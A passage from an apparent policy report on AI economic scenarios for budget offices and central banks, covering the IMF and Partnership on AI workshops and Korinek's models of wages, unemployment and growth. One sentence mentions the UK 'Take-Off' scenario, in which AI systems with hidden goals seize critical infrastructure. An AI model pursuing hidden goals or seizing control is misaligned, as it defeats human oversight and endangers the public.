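The Government Office for Science deliberately gives no likelihoods for its scenarios. It reasons that under deep uncertainty people don't even know the range of possible outcomes, and calculating probabilities cannot fix that. Partnership on AI's *Steering AI’s Economic Impacts, Before They Arrive* offers a more practical reason: a concrete future gives participants something to work on together, while probabilities lead to an abstract debate.

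A finance ministry will still want rough odds when it decides how much to spend on preparing, but percentages that add up to 100 only make sense if exactly one scenario can count as the outcome. The five British scenarios don't meet this condition, because the real future could mix several of them or pass from one to another. The Forecasting Research Institute met it by asking which of its three descriptions a panel of experts would choose as the best overall match for AI at the end of 2030. On average, the economists gave slow progress 39 per cent and rapid progress 14 per cent.

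Averages like these hide a lot of disagreement. The middle half of the AI experts gave slow progress probabilities from 16.5 to 60 per cent. A workshop could leave probabilities out, and a separate panel could supply them later, when money is at stake, as long as the ministry publishes the spread of opinion along with the average.

### Frozen policy or a government that reacts

Budget offices are used to holding policy fixed, and scenarios can do the same. The British scenarios leave out any response by the UK government so that departments can test different policies against the same background, though foreign governments do react, with export controls and pressure on AI companies. The results can be unrealistic, like the OBR's projection of debt at 300 per cent of GDP, but the cause is clear.

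Letting the government react is more realistic and reveals limits that a frozen scenario hides, such as a tax reform that takes four years when revenue falls in two. But participants may assume a clever and prompt response that makes the problem disappear. Running the frozen version first guards against this by showing them how much the response has to achieve.

"Frozen" has to mean something different for a central bank, because no central bank would hold its interest rate constant for five years while the economy boomed or slumped. It makes sense to hold the framework fixed, meaning the inflation target and the usual way of pursuing it, and let the rate move.

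### How extreme the extreme case should be

Published forecasts give no natural upper limit for the scenarios. AI Frontiers found estimates ranging from 0.1 to 30 per cent for what AI would add to annual growth over the next decade. At 30 per cent growth, an economy more than doubles in three years. Its public finances would then depend almost entirely on interest rates and on who owned the machines, and past data do not help to predict either.

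Very extreme scenarios also change what people talk about. Fathom's *The Ashby Workshops* (2026) describes a session in which participants had to respond to AI that could replace every job by 2030. They arrived with ideas about unemployment insurance and retraining, and ended up asking what human participation in the economy is for. That question is worthwhile, but discussing it would not show a treasury whether its tax system could survive a fall in wages. In "Take-Off", the most extreme British scenario, AI systems with hidden goals gain control of critical infrastructure, a situation in which a finance ministry would have little to contribute.

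A fiscal or monetary institution needs a scenario severe enough to make one of its policy instruments fail, but mild enough that it still has decisions to make. One way to find one is to work backward from a failure. Officials can ask how far wage income would have to fall before the government missed its target, or how many borrowers would have to lose their jobs before banks ran short of capital. They can then ask what kind of AI transition would cause that.

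The mild scenarios need as much care, because AI can overtake them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's slow case for 2030, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. The Government Office for Science cites an estimate from the evaluator METR that by February 2026, the month the survey closed, leading models could complete software tasks of about 12 hours around 50 per cent of the time. In software, AI had therefore more or less reached the slow case four years early, although METR's tasks are tidier than freelance work and the slow case also includes robots that can unload dishwashers in some homes.

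### The IMF exercise of December 2025

The IMF's workshop on 10 and 11 December 2025 is the fullest attempt so far to run such scenarios with economists from an official institution. The IMF held it with the Economics of Transformative AI Initiative, the research group that Korinek leads at the University of Virginia. The Windfall Trust helped design the scenarios and run the discussions. On the first day, speakers from RAND and Google DeepMind described AI's progress, and economists presented papers on growth, competition and jobs. The scenario exercise took place in private on the second day. The IMF's programme, *Workshop on Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), scheduled half a day for it.

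Both scenarios assume that AI matches human experts within five years and that by the early 2030s, with the help of robots, it can technically do most intellectual and physical tasks. The organisers took this timetable from the heads of leading AI companies, knowing that it was much faster than the median economic forecast. They wanted to prepare for "out-of-distribution events", which are unlike anything in the data forecasters learn from.

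In the first scenario, "baseline diffusion", many countries pass restrictive AI laws and strongly protect jobs. Licensing rules and the cost of human supervision slow the use of AI in services, and safety standards keep robots out of many mines, factories and building sites. In 2027 investors lose faith in the AI companies' projections, and firms that borrowed to build data centres get into financial trouble. In the second, "runaway diffusion", few rules apply and AI agents help spread the technology. Robots build more robots, some firms have no employees, and human workers are optional in much of the economy.

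The participants split into six groups of seven or eight, each with two facilitators. Each group had one scenario and its own topics. Across the groups, these included growth, public policy, migration, trade and financial stability. In the first round, "Status Quo", groups worked out what would happen if governments did nothing new. In the second, "Governments Respond", they added the policy changes they considered likely or important. Speakers from each group then reported to everyone.

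If policies did not change, participants expected AI to raise productivity and output within five years in both scenarios, and more so with runaway diffusion. They also expected widespread job losses in both. Under baseline diffusion, they expected licences, unions and political influence to protect older workers. Younger and less experienced people would be more at risk, and some would stop looking for work. Participants could not say whether prices would rise or fall. Automation would push prices down by increasing supply, and unemployment would do the same by reducing household spending, but heavy investment by firms would push them up.

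Migration was one of the few topics on which the two scenarios had different implications. If AI spread everywhere quickly, rich countries would need fewer migrants and politicians would have more reason to keep them out. If it spread unevenly, people who lost their jobs might move to countries where machines had not yet taken over the same work.

In the second round, participants concluded that higher corporate taxes would replace only part of the lost tax on wages, because companies can move capital abroad and countries compete for it. Countries that mainly import AI services would have the most difficulty. Participants preferred to tax rents (profits beyond what a business needs to keep going) and individuals' capital income, and they advised against crude taxes on robots. Benefits would have to depend less on having a job. Governments might also need to pay for energy supply and help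 small firms adopt AI, although participants thought many would lack the money, especially with runaway diffusion.

### What the exercise can and cannot support

Fixing capability was a good decision for a half-day meeting, because the dispute over when AGI will arrive could easily have taken up the whole morning. It also directed attention to adoption, which governments can influence. But the exercise does not cover slow AI progress, which the economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey considered almost three times as likely as rapid progress. Slow progress can also do damage. In "Slow Burn", the mildest British scenario, a fall in AI share prices in 2028 reduces credit and business investment in the UK, and a government that had borrowed in expectation of an AI boom would be even worse off.

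The two scenarios also differ in more than the speed of diffusion. Only baseline diffusion includes the financial setback of 2027, so a group that found different risks to banks in the two scenarios could not attribute the difference to diffusion alone. Baseline diffusion also includes restrictive laws and job protection, so "Status Quo" held fiscal and monetary frameworks fixed but assumed a good deal of new regulation.

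"Constrained diffusion" would have been a clearer name for the IMF's "baseline" scenario, in which AI can do most human tasks by the early 2030s. A minister who heard that the IMF had examined a "baseline" and a "runaway" case might reasonably assume that the first was the ordinary forecast. CBO's baseline, by comparison, adds a small allowance for AI to productivity growth. When the Forecasting Research Institute compared nine government and private forecasts of US growth in the second half of this decade, eight fell between 1.9 and 2.1 per cent a year.

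The findings are the qualitative judgements of informed people. Barhoumi and colleagues report that growth effects are "weaker" in one scenario and that social spending "could rise sharply", without giving numbers or years. One would expect this from a morning of brainstorming intended to generate ideas. The instruction for the second round makes the policy conclusions harder to interpret, because the results combine responses that participants found likely, which are predictions, with responses they found important, which are advice.

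Participants came from ten institutions: the IMF, the Board of Governors of the US Federal Reserve, Google DeepMind, RAND, the Peterson Institute, the Partnership on AI, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (a Canadian think tank), the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Northwestern University and the University of Virginia. The Federal Reserve was the only central bank, and no budget office or finance ministry took part. IMF economists know a great deal about public finances, but people who run a tax authority or have to get a budget through parliament might have had different views about which responses were likely.

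### The workshop of July 2026

The Partnership on AI and the Windfall Trust held a comparable workshop in Washington on 29 and 30 July. The IMF had asked what would happen in each scenario, whereas these organisers asked 46 participants what governments and others should start doing in 2026 that would make sense in either of two scenarios for 2030. About a third of the participants came from industry, including leading AI companies, and most of the rest came from trade unions and civil society.

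Both scenarios draw partly on AI capability projections the OECD published in February. In the "Slow" scenario, AI progress slows and mainly affects office work. Workers get fewer hours, more contract work and less predictable incomes, but unemployment stays low enough that politicians feel no pressure to act. In the "Fast" scenario, AI improves faster than it does now, robots improve with it, and jobs disappear more quickly than new ones appear. The gains go mostly to people who own assets, before tax and welfare systems have time to adapt.

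The Slow scenario is the better designed of the two because it poses a different problem from Fast. If a government had arranged to increase support when unemployment rose, the increase would come too late in Fast and might never come in Slow. The IMF's milder scenario, by comparison, mostly produced smaller versions of the effects in its severe one.

One group discussed the United States and another the rest of the world. Both revised a list of possible recommendations and then voted on them. Proposals with stronger support in the American group included taxing the wealth that AI creates, extending collective bargaining and making unemployment insurance more generous. Members also favoured expanding Medicare and Social Security, the existing federal programmes for health care and pensions, into services for everyone, partly because there might be no time to create new ones in the Fast future.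 The global group preferred open AI models trained on local data, worker protections in public procurement, a say for workers in how employers use AI, and better international data on jobs.

Using two scenarios helped show whether support for job training depended on the pace of AI progress. American participants generally wanted more training in both scenarios. Global participants saw it as useful mainly in the Slow scenario and turned to public investment and social protection in the Fast one, which suggests that they did not expect enough jobs to train people for. If they are right, the value of a large training programme depends on AI progress being slow.

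The voting produced a clearer list of priorities than the IMF exercise, but the priorities reflect who attended. A gathering with many union representatives will probably support collective bargaining, and a starting list makes some ideas easier to choose than others. The Windfall Trust also helped organise both workshops, and the Partnership on AI took part in the first, so agreement between the workshops is weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be.

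### Where scenario sets go wrong

Scenarios that differ only in degree are the easiest to write and often the least useful. In a paper summarised by Windfall Trust, the economists Jessica Wachter and Jonathan Wachter calculate the growth needed to justify AI companies' investment plans. Their three scenarios assume zero, one or two further productivity booms in 2029 and 2030, and add between 5 and 58 percentage points to GDP by 2030. All three describe the same process at different strengths, so a budget office could get much the same from a sensitivity analysis. It would learn more from a second scenario in which the companies had invested too much.

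The same summary shows how one case can become the forecast. Windfall Trust calls its "moderate" case, which has no further boom, the most relevant for decisions and treats the other two as tail risks. But the model assumes a 50 per cent chance of a boom in each of the two years. If the years are independent, the chance of no boom is one in four, and a single boom is the most likely result. There may be good reasons to distrust the 50 per cent figure, but then the figure needs changing, because calling the lowest case moderate does not alter its probability. Even in the economists' survey, where the middle case is the most likely, slightly more than half of the probability lies outside it.

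For a budget office, the most common fault in a scenario is a lack of usable numbers. The British scenarios describe AI in detail, but Transformation Economy puts unemployment only at "recession-era levels". In the UK that could mean about 8.5 per cent, the peak after the 2008 financial crisis, or nearly 12 per cent, as in 1984, and the two would have very different effects on benefit spending. Some of the other descriptions are easier to convert into numbers. In Augmented Growth, the economy could grow by as much as a third over the 2030s, or 2.9 per cent a year.

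To project debt, a modeller needs at least growth, inflation, interest rates, employment, wages and profits for every year of the scenario. The 2030 scenario that Windfall Trust presented at the Peterson Institute has figures only for growth and underemployment, so the modeller has to assume the rest. Korinek and colleagues go further by using a model to turn assumptions about AI into paths for output, wages and unemployment.

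## From assumptions about AI to output, wages and unemployment

Economists who model AI usually split work into tasks, assume how quickly machines take those tasks over, and calculate the effect on output and wages. Korinek has built two such models with different co-authors. The first, from 2024, covers the economy's path to AGI and shows why wages might rise for a while and then collapse. The second, released in September, covers only the United States and stops at the start of 2030, but it adds unemployment and produces figures that a budget office could use in a projection.

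### Why wages could rise and then collapse

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, rank tasks by complexity, which they prefer to measure by the computing power a machine would need. The tasks are very small, so teaching economics involves several, such as recalling theories, preparing slides and noticing whether students look confused. In this model, new jobs only recombine these tasks, so technology never creates the new kinds of task that have supported the labour share in the past.

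At any moment there is a threshold of complexity, which rises as computing improves. People or machines can do the tasks below it, and only people can do those above it. If $\Phi$ is the share of tasks below the threshold, output is

$$Y = A\left[\Phi^{1/\sigma}K^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma} + (1-\Phi)^{1/\sigma}L^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}\right]^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}$$

as long as labour is scarce. $A$, $K$ and $L$ are technology, capital and labour, as before. The new symbol, $\sigma$, is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms can make do with less of one task by using more of another. At zero, every product needs all tasks in fixed proportions. Korinek and Suh use 0.5, so tasks still depend heavily on one another.

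Automation pushes wages in two directions. Firms can spread plentiful capital over more tasks, which raises output and makes the remaining human work more valuable. But displaced workers crowd into that remaining work, which lowers their pay. The first effect is stronger while few tasks are automated, and the second takes over later. Labour stops being scarce once

$$\Phi \geq \frac{K}{K+L}$$

Beyond that point, there are more workers than the human-only tasks can usefully absorb, so some have to compete directly with machines, even though machines still can't do everything. Output becomes $Y = A(K+L)$, which adds capital and labor together as Korinek's equation for AGI does, and a worker earns only what a unit of capital earns.

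In Korinek and Suh's model, wages could fall steeply. The model starts with 61 per cent of tasks automated and 4.6 units of capital per unit of labour, so the critical share is 4.6/5.6, or 82 per cent. If the capital stock never changed, the wage would start at 2.8 times its eventual floor and fall to 2.3 times the floor with 70 per cent of tasks automated, 1.2 times with 80 per cent, and the floor itself with 82 per cent. By then, wages would have fallen by 64 per cent and output would have risen by 31 per cent, with 18 per cent of tasks still not automated.

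The capital stock would change, however. Automation raises the return on capital, so people invest more, and the extra machines make labour scarce again. If human abilities have no upper limit, wages depend on a race between automation and investment. In the long run, capital can grow at

$$g_K = \frac{A-\rho-\delta}{\eta} = \frac{0.5-0.04-0.10}{2} = 0.18$$

where $\rho$ is the rate at which households discount the future, $\delta$ the rate at which capital wears out and $\eta$ their reluctance to let consumption vary over time. Suppose the share of tasks left to people shrinks at a steady rate. If the rate is above 18 per cent a year, wages collapse. Between 9 and 18 per cent they keep growing, though faster automation slows them down. Below 9 per cent, faster automation makes wages grow faster. The business-as-usual scenario has a rate of 1 per cent, which gives long-run wage growth of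 2 per cent a year.

In this model the economy also grows by 18 per cent a year after AGI, the figure that AI Frontiers compared with Acemoglu's estimate. That rate depends heavily on $A$, the output that a unit of capital produces in a year. If $A$ were 0.3 instead of 0.5, growth after AGI would be 8 per cent.

If human abilities have an upper limit, investment cannot prevent wages from collapsing, because once $\Phi$ reaches 1, the wage equals $A$ regardless of how much capital there is. In the simulation where AGI arrives after five years, wages collapse after about three years.

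Korinek and Suh also simulate a fourth scenario, which Korinek's magazine article left out. AI quickly automates a large share of work, perhaps most office work, but a long tail of harder tasks remains. Wages collapse almost as they do in the five-year AGI scenario, then begin to recover around the ninth year, when there is enough capital to make labour scarce again. In the early years, a finance ministry would find it very hard to tell which of these two scenarios it was in, although workers would need temporary support in this one and a permanent replacement for wages in the AGI scenario.

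Two extensions are useful for planning. The first adds an input to production that nobody can make more of, such as land or minerals, and wages then eventually collapse even under business as usual. When that fixed input receives 10 per cent of income, wages peak after about ten years, and labour stops being scarce after 25. The second extension lets a government slow automation to protect wages. In the twenty-year AGI scenario, it would have to start doing so in about the fourteenth year. Wages would then keep growing, but the country would give up a little output at first and eventually almost all the output it could have had.

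The model has no unemployment, because wages fall until everyone has work. It also has a single representative household that owns all the capital, so falling wages don't make anyone poor. The 2026 model deals with the first problem and partly with the second.

### The Anthropic Institute's model and its inputs

Korinek and colleagues published their September paper through the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to Anthropic, an AI developer with a commercial stake in the subject. They used Anthropic's Claude models to help with research and writing, and used data on Claude's users to estimate how much work AI affects today. But the equations and parameters are public, and an online tool lets anyone change the main assumptions. Acemoglu and other outside economists commented on a draft, according to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, though nobody asked them to endorse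 the conclusions. Any bias would most likely enter through the inputs for 2030, because outsiders can recompute everything that follows from them.

The model divides workers into two groups. Cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) employ 62.4 per cent of workers and are the only occupations AI affects directly. The rest work in other jobs, from electrician to carer. Without AI, GDP would grow by 2 per cent a year, the labour share would stay at 60 per cent and unemployment would stay at 3.8 per cent. Six inputs describe AI and the difficulty of adjusting to it.

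| Input | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks affected, as a share of all work ($m$) | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Diffusion: how often people use AI for those tasks ($d$) | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Gain per task, in logs ($a$) | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Share of AI use that is automated ($\psi$) | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task ($\rho$) | – | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
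| Effectiveness of job search in the other group ($\mu$) | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

The first two inputs treat AI's capability and its use separately. Their product is the share of all work done with AI, which was 1.4 per cent in mid-2026 and reaches 4, 12 or 30 per cent by 2030, depending on the scenario. The extreme scenario therefore requires a roughly twentyfold increase in three and a half years. Korinek and colleagues based their figure for current diffusion on a Census Bureau survey in which 18 per cent of firms used AI, but chose a lower number because those firms use it for only some of their work.

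The gain per task is the reduction in cost when AI does the work or helps with it. A log gain of 0.30 means 35 per cent more output for the same effort, 0.45 means 57 per cent more, and 0.80 means more than twice as much. Trials and leading firms provide some evidence for the current values, but the increase to 0.80 is an assumption.

How much work people lose depends on the next two inputs, which are whether AI does tasks alone or helps workers do them, and how many new tasks appear. A task stays with labour when AI helps a worker do it, but the income from it goes to capital when AI does it alone. About half of the conversations on Claude's website look like automation, as does about three-quarters of the use by businesses that connect to Claude through their own software. Earlier research found that about one new task appeared for every two that automation removed between 1987 and 2017.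 The modest scenario continues that pattern, and the extreme scenario assumes no new tasks.

The last input is how easily workers change occupation. In normal times, about one in seven people who find a job moves between cognitive and other work. To match this, the model counts a laid-off office worker who looks for a job outside cognitive work as 17 per cent of a regular applicant. In the extreme scenario, the figure is 4 per cent because so many people are looking at once for jobs that don't yet exist.

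A seventh input, the rate at which employers outside cognitive work advertise the extra jobs they need to fill, partly offsets the sixth. Each month, they advertise 10 per cent of these jobs in the modest scenario, 25 per cent in the substantial one and 50 per cent in the extreme one. Unemployment in the extreme scenario would be higher if they recruited more slowly.

### Results for 2030

| At the start of 2030 | Without AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
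|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, relative to the path without AI | 0 | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage, relative to the path without AI | 0 | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations | 0 | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other occupations | 0 | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
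| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

The modest scenario adds 0.4 percentage points to growth, so a budget office could reproduce most of it with an ordinary sensitivity analysis. Growth in the substantial scenario is 5.4 per cent, well above the 3.5 per cent that the median economist in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected under rapid AI progress. The scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027, although Korinek told Axios (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026) that the next year or two would show how quickly capability, diffusion and productivity were rising.

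In the extreme scenario, the average wage rises while the labour share falls by a quarter. Total labour income is almost the same as it would have been without AI, because workers receive 45.2 per cent of an economy that is 32.4 per cent larger, which equals 59.8 per cent of GDP without AI. Owners of capital receive almost all of the gain, which matters for tax revenue. Among workers, cognitive occupations lose 31 per cent of their total pay, and other occupations gain nearly the same amount. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9 per cent of GDP, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare combined, would restore the cognitive group's income.

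Unemployment rises because employers of cognitive workers cut jobs faster than other employers fill new ones. If workers could change occupation freely, the extreme scenario would have 23 per cent fewer cognitive workers and 39 per cent more workers in other occupations. By 2030, cognitive work has lost jobs equal to about 13 per cent of the labour force. Other occupations have absorbed about 5 per cent, and the remaining 8 per cent has been added to unemployment.

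The extreme scenario falls well short of AGI. AI could do 80 per cent of cognitive work (0.5/0.624) but does less than half of it, and it does no physical work. This is why average wages rise in this scenario but collapse in Korinek and Suh's model. A finance ministry that wants to test its budget against AGI would need a harsher scenario.

### The extreme case by hand

A few lines of arithmetic lead from the inputs to a GDP figure. AI affects half of all work, and people use it for 60 per cent of that half:

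$$m \times d = 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.30$$

AI therefore takes part in 30 per cent of all work. All of that work is cognitive, and cognitive work makes up 62.4 per cent of all work, so AI takes part in 48 per cent of cognitive work (0.30/0.624).

The saving is 0.30 times the gain of 0.80, or 0.24. Labour accounts for 60 per cent of costs, so total factor productivity rises by about 0.6 × 0.24 = 0.144 in logs, or 15 per cent. The exact solution is 13.4 per cent. GDP rises by more than twice as much, because automation also requires new capital.

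That demand makes capital more expensive. If $R$ is the rental price of capital, its rise is approximately

$$\Delta \ln R \approx \frac{1}{\varepsilon + \sigma/s_L}\left[mda + \frac{\big((1-\rho)-(1-\sigma)a\big)\,\psi md}{s_K}\right]$$

Here $\rho$ is the number of new tasks per automated task, $s_L$ and $s_K$ are the initial shares of labour and capital (0.6 and 0.4), and $\sigma$ is again 0.5. The elasticity of capital supply, $\varepsilon$, is 3, so the capital stock grows by 3 per cent for every 1 per cent rise in its rental price. The share of all work that AI does alone, $\psi md$, is 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.27. The formula then gives (0.24 + 0.405)/3.83, or 0.168.

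All the pieces of the GDP equation are now available:

$$\Delta \ln Y \approx mda + (1-\rho)\,\psi md - (1-\sigma)\,\psi mda - \sigma\,\frac{s_K}{s_L}\,\Delta \ln R$$

$$\Delta \ln Y \approx 0.24 + 0.27 - 0.108 - 0.056 = 0.346$$

The first term is the direct saving. The second is the gain from machines taking over whole tasks, which frees people to produce something else. The third is a deduction for bottlenecks, since cheap automated work is worth less when the work that still needs people hasn't become cheaper too. The fourth is a deduction for the higher price of capital. A log gain of 0.346 is an increase of 41 per cent.

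This is an approximation, and the paper's exact equations give about 43 per cent if every displaced worker has found a new job. The published figure of 32.4 per cent is lower because many are still without one in 2030. In a version where cognitive wages fall freely and unemployment stays low, the GDP gain is 36.6 per cent. That is still below 43 per cent because too many people remain in cognitive jobs where they produce less than they could elsewhere. Slow movement between occupations therefore seems to explain more of the shortfall than unemployment does.

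In this calculation, the extreme scenario requires investors to put more than half of GDP into extra capital every year, on top of normal investment. The capital stock in that scenario is 56 per cent larger than it would be without AI. Capital in this model is normally worth about 3.5 times annual GDP, so the addition is worth nearly two years of GDP, and investors would have to pay for it within three and a half years. Even the substantial scenario needs about 14 per cent of GDP a year.

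Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their value for $\varepsilon$ is higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. They defend it on the grounds that data centres take only a year or two to build and that investors around the world can finance them. Much cheaper computing hardware would also help. But an economy that invested on this scale would have to borrow enormous sums abroad or cut consumption drastically, and the model does not account for whether either is feasible.

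### Where the public would set the inputs

In August the polling firm Morning Consult asked 10,980 US adults when AI would be able to do eight tasks, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. It also asked how widely people would use AI, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation. Korinek and colleagues converted the answers into inputs and ran the model once for each of the 3,259 people who answered every question.

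In the median result, GDP is 8.6 per cent above the path without AI and unemployment is 4.6 per cent, which is close to the substantial scenario. The middle half of the GDP results runs from 3 to 19 per cent above that path. Respondents were not asked about GDP, so these results are not public forecasts of it.

The match with the substantial scenario also depends on which survey question is used for the first input. Cognitive workers' answers about the eight tasks suggest they expected AI to be able to do 71 per cent of knowledge work by 2030. When the survey asked about their own working hours, the median answer was 27 per cent, which would put the tasks affected at about 17 per cent of all work, less than in the modest scenario. People may underestimate how exposed their own jobs are, or a list of eight tasks may miss most of what a job involves. A planner using a survey to choose inputs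 would have to pick one of the two answers, and that choice could move the result from one scenario to another.

### How far the results depend on three assumptions

The supply of capital matters most for wages. To first order, the average wage changes by

$$\Delta \ln w \approx mda - \frac{s_K}{s_L}\,\Delta \ln R$$

so workers receive whatever remains of the productivity gain after capital has become more expensive. In the extreme scenario, cutting $\varepsilon$ from 3 to 1 reduces the GDP gain from 32.4 to 21.3 per cent and turns a 9.7 per cent rise in the average wage into a 9.2 per cent fall. If capital were available without limit at an unchanged price, GDP would be 43.3 per cent higher and wages 30.1 per cent higher. Given how much investment the standard case requires, the lower value deserves at least as much attention from planners.

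Wage rigidity, or how slowly pay adjusts, affects whether cognitive workers bear their losses mainly through lower pay or unemployment. Korinek and colleagues assume that the gap between the actual cognitive wage and the wage that would keep everyone employed halves each year. Evidence on people who stay in their jobs suggests slower adjustment, while evidence on new hires suggests faster adjustment. If wages adjusted immediately in the extreme scenario, cognitive pay would be 42 per cent lower than without AI, but overall unemployment would be only 3.1 per cent. If the gap took about seven years to halve, cognitive pay would be 2.8 per cent higher than without AI and unemployment would be 15.2 per cent. GDP would differ much less, at 36.6 per cent above the path without AI in the first case and 29.2 per cent above it in the second. The same technology could therefore leave a government with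 mainly a wage problem or mainly an unemployment problem, at similar levels of output.

The elasticity of substitution between tasks, $\sigma$, matters less up to 2030. If everyone finds work again, the exact equations give a GDP gain of about 41 per cent with $\sigma$ at 0.25, 43 per cent at 0.5 and 50 per cent at 1. $\sigma$ has little effect because people still do 70 per cent of the work without AI. It could matter far more closer to full automation. When Korinek and Suh set it at 0.2 and assume ten units of capital per unit of labour, wages rise until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks, then fall by about 85 per cent.

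The value of $\sigma$ also affects which jobs shrink. According to Anthropic, some reviewers doubted that the occupations most exposed to AI would shrink, since customers might buy much more legal advice or software if it were cheaper. With $\sigma$ below 1, extra demand never fully makes up for the labour saved. Cognitive employment would grow through substitution alone only if substitution were very easy, with $\sigma$ above roughly 2.35 even in the modest scenario. The reviewers' case looks stronger if AI mostly helps workers or creates about as many tasks as it removes.

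The three published scenarios also raise the power of AI and its disruptiveness together, so they omit a combination that is worse for workers. In a footnote, Korinek and colleagues keep the substantial scenario's capability, diffusion and gain per task, but take automation, new tasks and job search from the extreme one and set $\varepsilon$ at 1. GDP rises by only 7.2 per cent, and labour income falls by an amount equal to 4.3 per cent of GDP without AI. Protecting cognitive workers' income would then take 84 per cent of the gain, compared with about a third in the extreme scenario. A budget office should probably run this case before the extreme one, because it assumes less powerful AI and leaves far less money for compensation.

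### What the model leaves out

The September model omits robots, so its output figures are too low if robots improve quickly, and it makes the labour market look too healthy. Displaced office workers can move into physical and personal work, and wages there rise by a third in the extreme scenario, only because AI does not automate that work. Capable robots would take away much of this alternative employment, which would raise unemployment or lower wages. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) concludes that fully automating production, so that machines can make more machines, would have dramatic effects. The September model stops in 2030 largely because robots could make it unreliable after that.

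In the model, people who lose their jobs don't cause a recession by spending less, so GDP is probably too high and unemployment too low when disruption is severe. The British Transformation Economy scenario does include this effect. The model also ignores the extra demand from building data centres, which would raise GDP and employment while construction lasts and could hide weak consumer spending in the first year or two.

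A financial crisis would also lower output and raise unemployment. The IMF's baseline-diffusion scenario has a financial setback in 2027, when the paths in this model start to separate. The extreme path depends on huge, uninterrupted investment, so a crisis could also slow the spread of AI. The model also leaves out the effect of faster growth on households' saving decisions, which could substantially raise returns on capital and, with them, interest rates.

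One of the model's smaller simplifications makes the results look better for workers. A displaced manager who finds work in another occupation immediately earns the full wage there, although in reality people who change occupation often take large pay cuts. The model also assumes that everyone within a group earns the same, so it can't show whether the losses fall on people with or without savings. No scenario includes a government response, which could make outcomes better or worse.

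### When research speeds itself up

AI could also accelerate research, including research on AI. In the September model this has very little effect. Research spending is a share of GDP, so a bigger economy does more research, and the stock of ideas then grows at the rate

$$g_A = \nu\,\frac{E^{\lambda}}{A^{1-\phi}}$$

where $A$ is the stock of ideas, $E$ research effort and $\nu$ a constant. Korinek and colleagues set $\lambda$ at 1, so doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. They set $1-\phi$ at 2.86, which means that ideas become much harder to find as the stock grows. In the extreme scenario the growth of ideas rises from 1.67 to 2.02 per cent a year, and by 2030 the stock is only 0.6 per cent larger than without AI.

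The model omits the most important feedback, in which new ideas make AI itself better at automating work. The inputs alone set the pace of AI's improvement, and the authors say the assumed gain per task already includes any gains from AI improving itself. The omission makes the research effect too low for a given set of inputs. But a planner shouldn't simply add a research boom to the extreme scenario, because that scenario's inputs may already include part of it.

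Suppose AI did all the research and better ideas increased research effort in proportion, so that $E$ in the equation grew along with $A$. This feedback loop would accelerate growth if $\lambda$ were greater than $1-\phi$. With $\lambda$ at 1 and $1-\phi$ at 2.86, the loop fades. Software might be different. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that the conventional test is whether algorithm quality has historically grown faster than the research inputs behind it. If it has, growth could become explosive once AI does the research.

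A second loop runs through the economy, because higher output pays for more machines, and some of those machines do research. Korinek and Suh combine the two loops in an extension of their model. Growth becomes explosive when

$$\frac{\Gamma}{(1-\Phi)(1-\theta)} > 1$$

where $\Gamma$ is the automated share of research, $\Phi$ the automated share of production, and $1-\theta$ again measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. An estimate for the last of these, which the September paper also uses, is 3.1. In this version of the model $\Phi$ equals capital's share of income, which reaches 55 per cent in the extreme scenario. Even with all research automated, the left-hand side would be 1/(0.45 × 3.1), or 0.72, so growth would not explode. It would once capital's share passed 68 per cent. This version assumes easier substitution between tasks than the main model, so bottlenecks hold growth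 back less.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find that explosive growth could require much less automation. They model research as a set of sectors that raise one another's productivity, and growth explodes if the technological and economic feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In their simulation, which is based on recent trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and only 5 per cent of tasks elsewhere leads to a singularity (infinite output in the equations) within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation advances fast enough.

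Korinek is an author of both 2026 papers, so the large gap between them comes from what each model includes rather than from a dispute between optimists and sceptics. The main difference is whether research improves the technology that does the research. Anthropic reports that several reviewers of the September paper thought it might underestimate this effect, while others considered its extreme scenario a thought experiment even without that effect.

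Some researchers have raised objections to the explosive results. Epoch AI argues that limits on how much research can happen in parallel could delay a singularity, since a million AI researchers may have to wait for the same experiment to finish. The philosopher Toby Ord shows that growth towards infinity is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, and that the time each trip round the loop takes strongly affects the outcome. He also describes growth that keeps accelerating without reaching infinity. The two kinds of growth might be hard to tell apart in a ten-year budget projection, because either could leave the historical range long before the mathematical difference mattered.

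## From the economy to the budget

A modeller turns a path for GDP, wages and unemployment into a budget by applying tax rates, benefit rules and interest rates to it. Budget offices have estimated almost all of these from an economy in which most income comes from work. In a baseline, or a sensitivity analysis built on one, the modeller changes the economy, keeps the rules and reports how far the debt ratio moves. In a tail-risk analysis, the modeller also has to consider which rules would stop holding. A projection in which ten million people lose their jobs at almost no cost to the Treasury may be arithmetically correct, but no legislature would leave the rules it relies on unchanged for thirty years.

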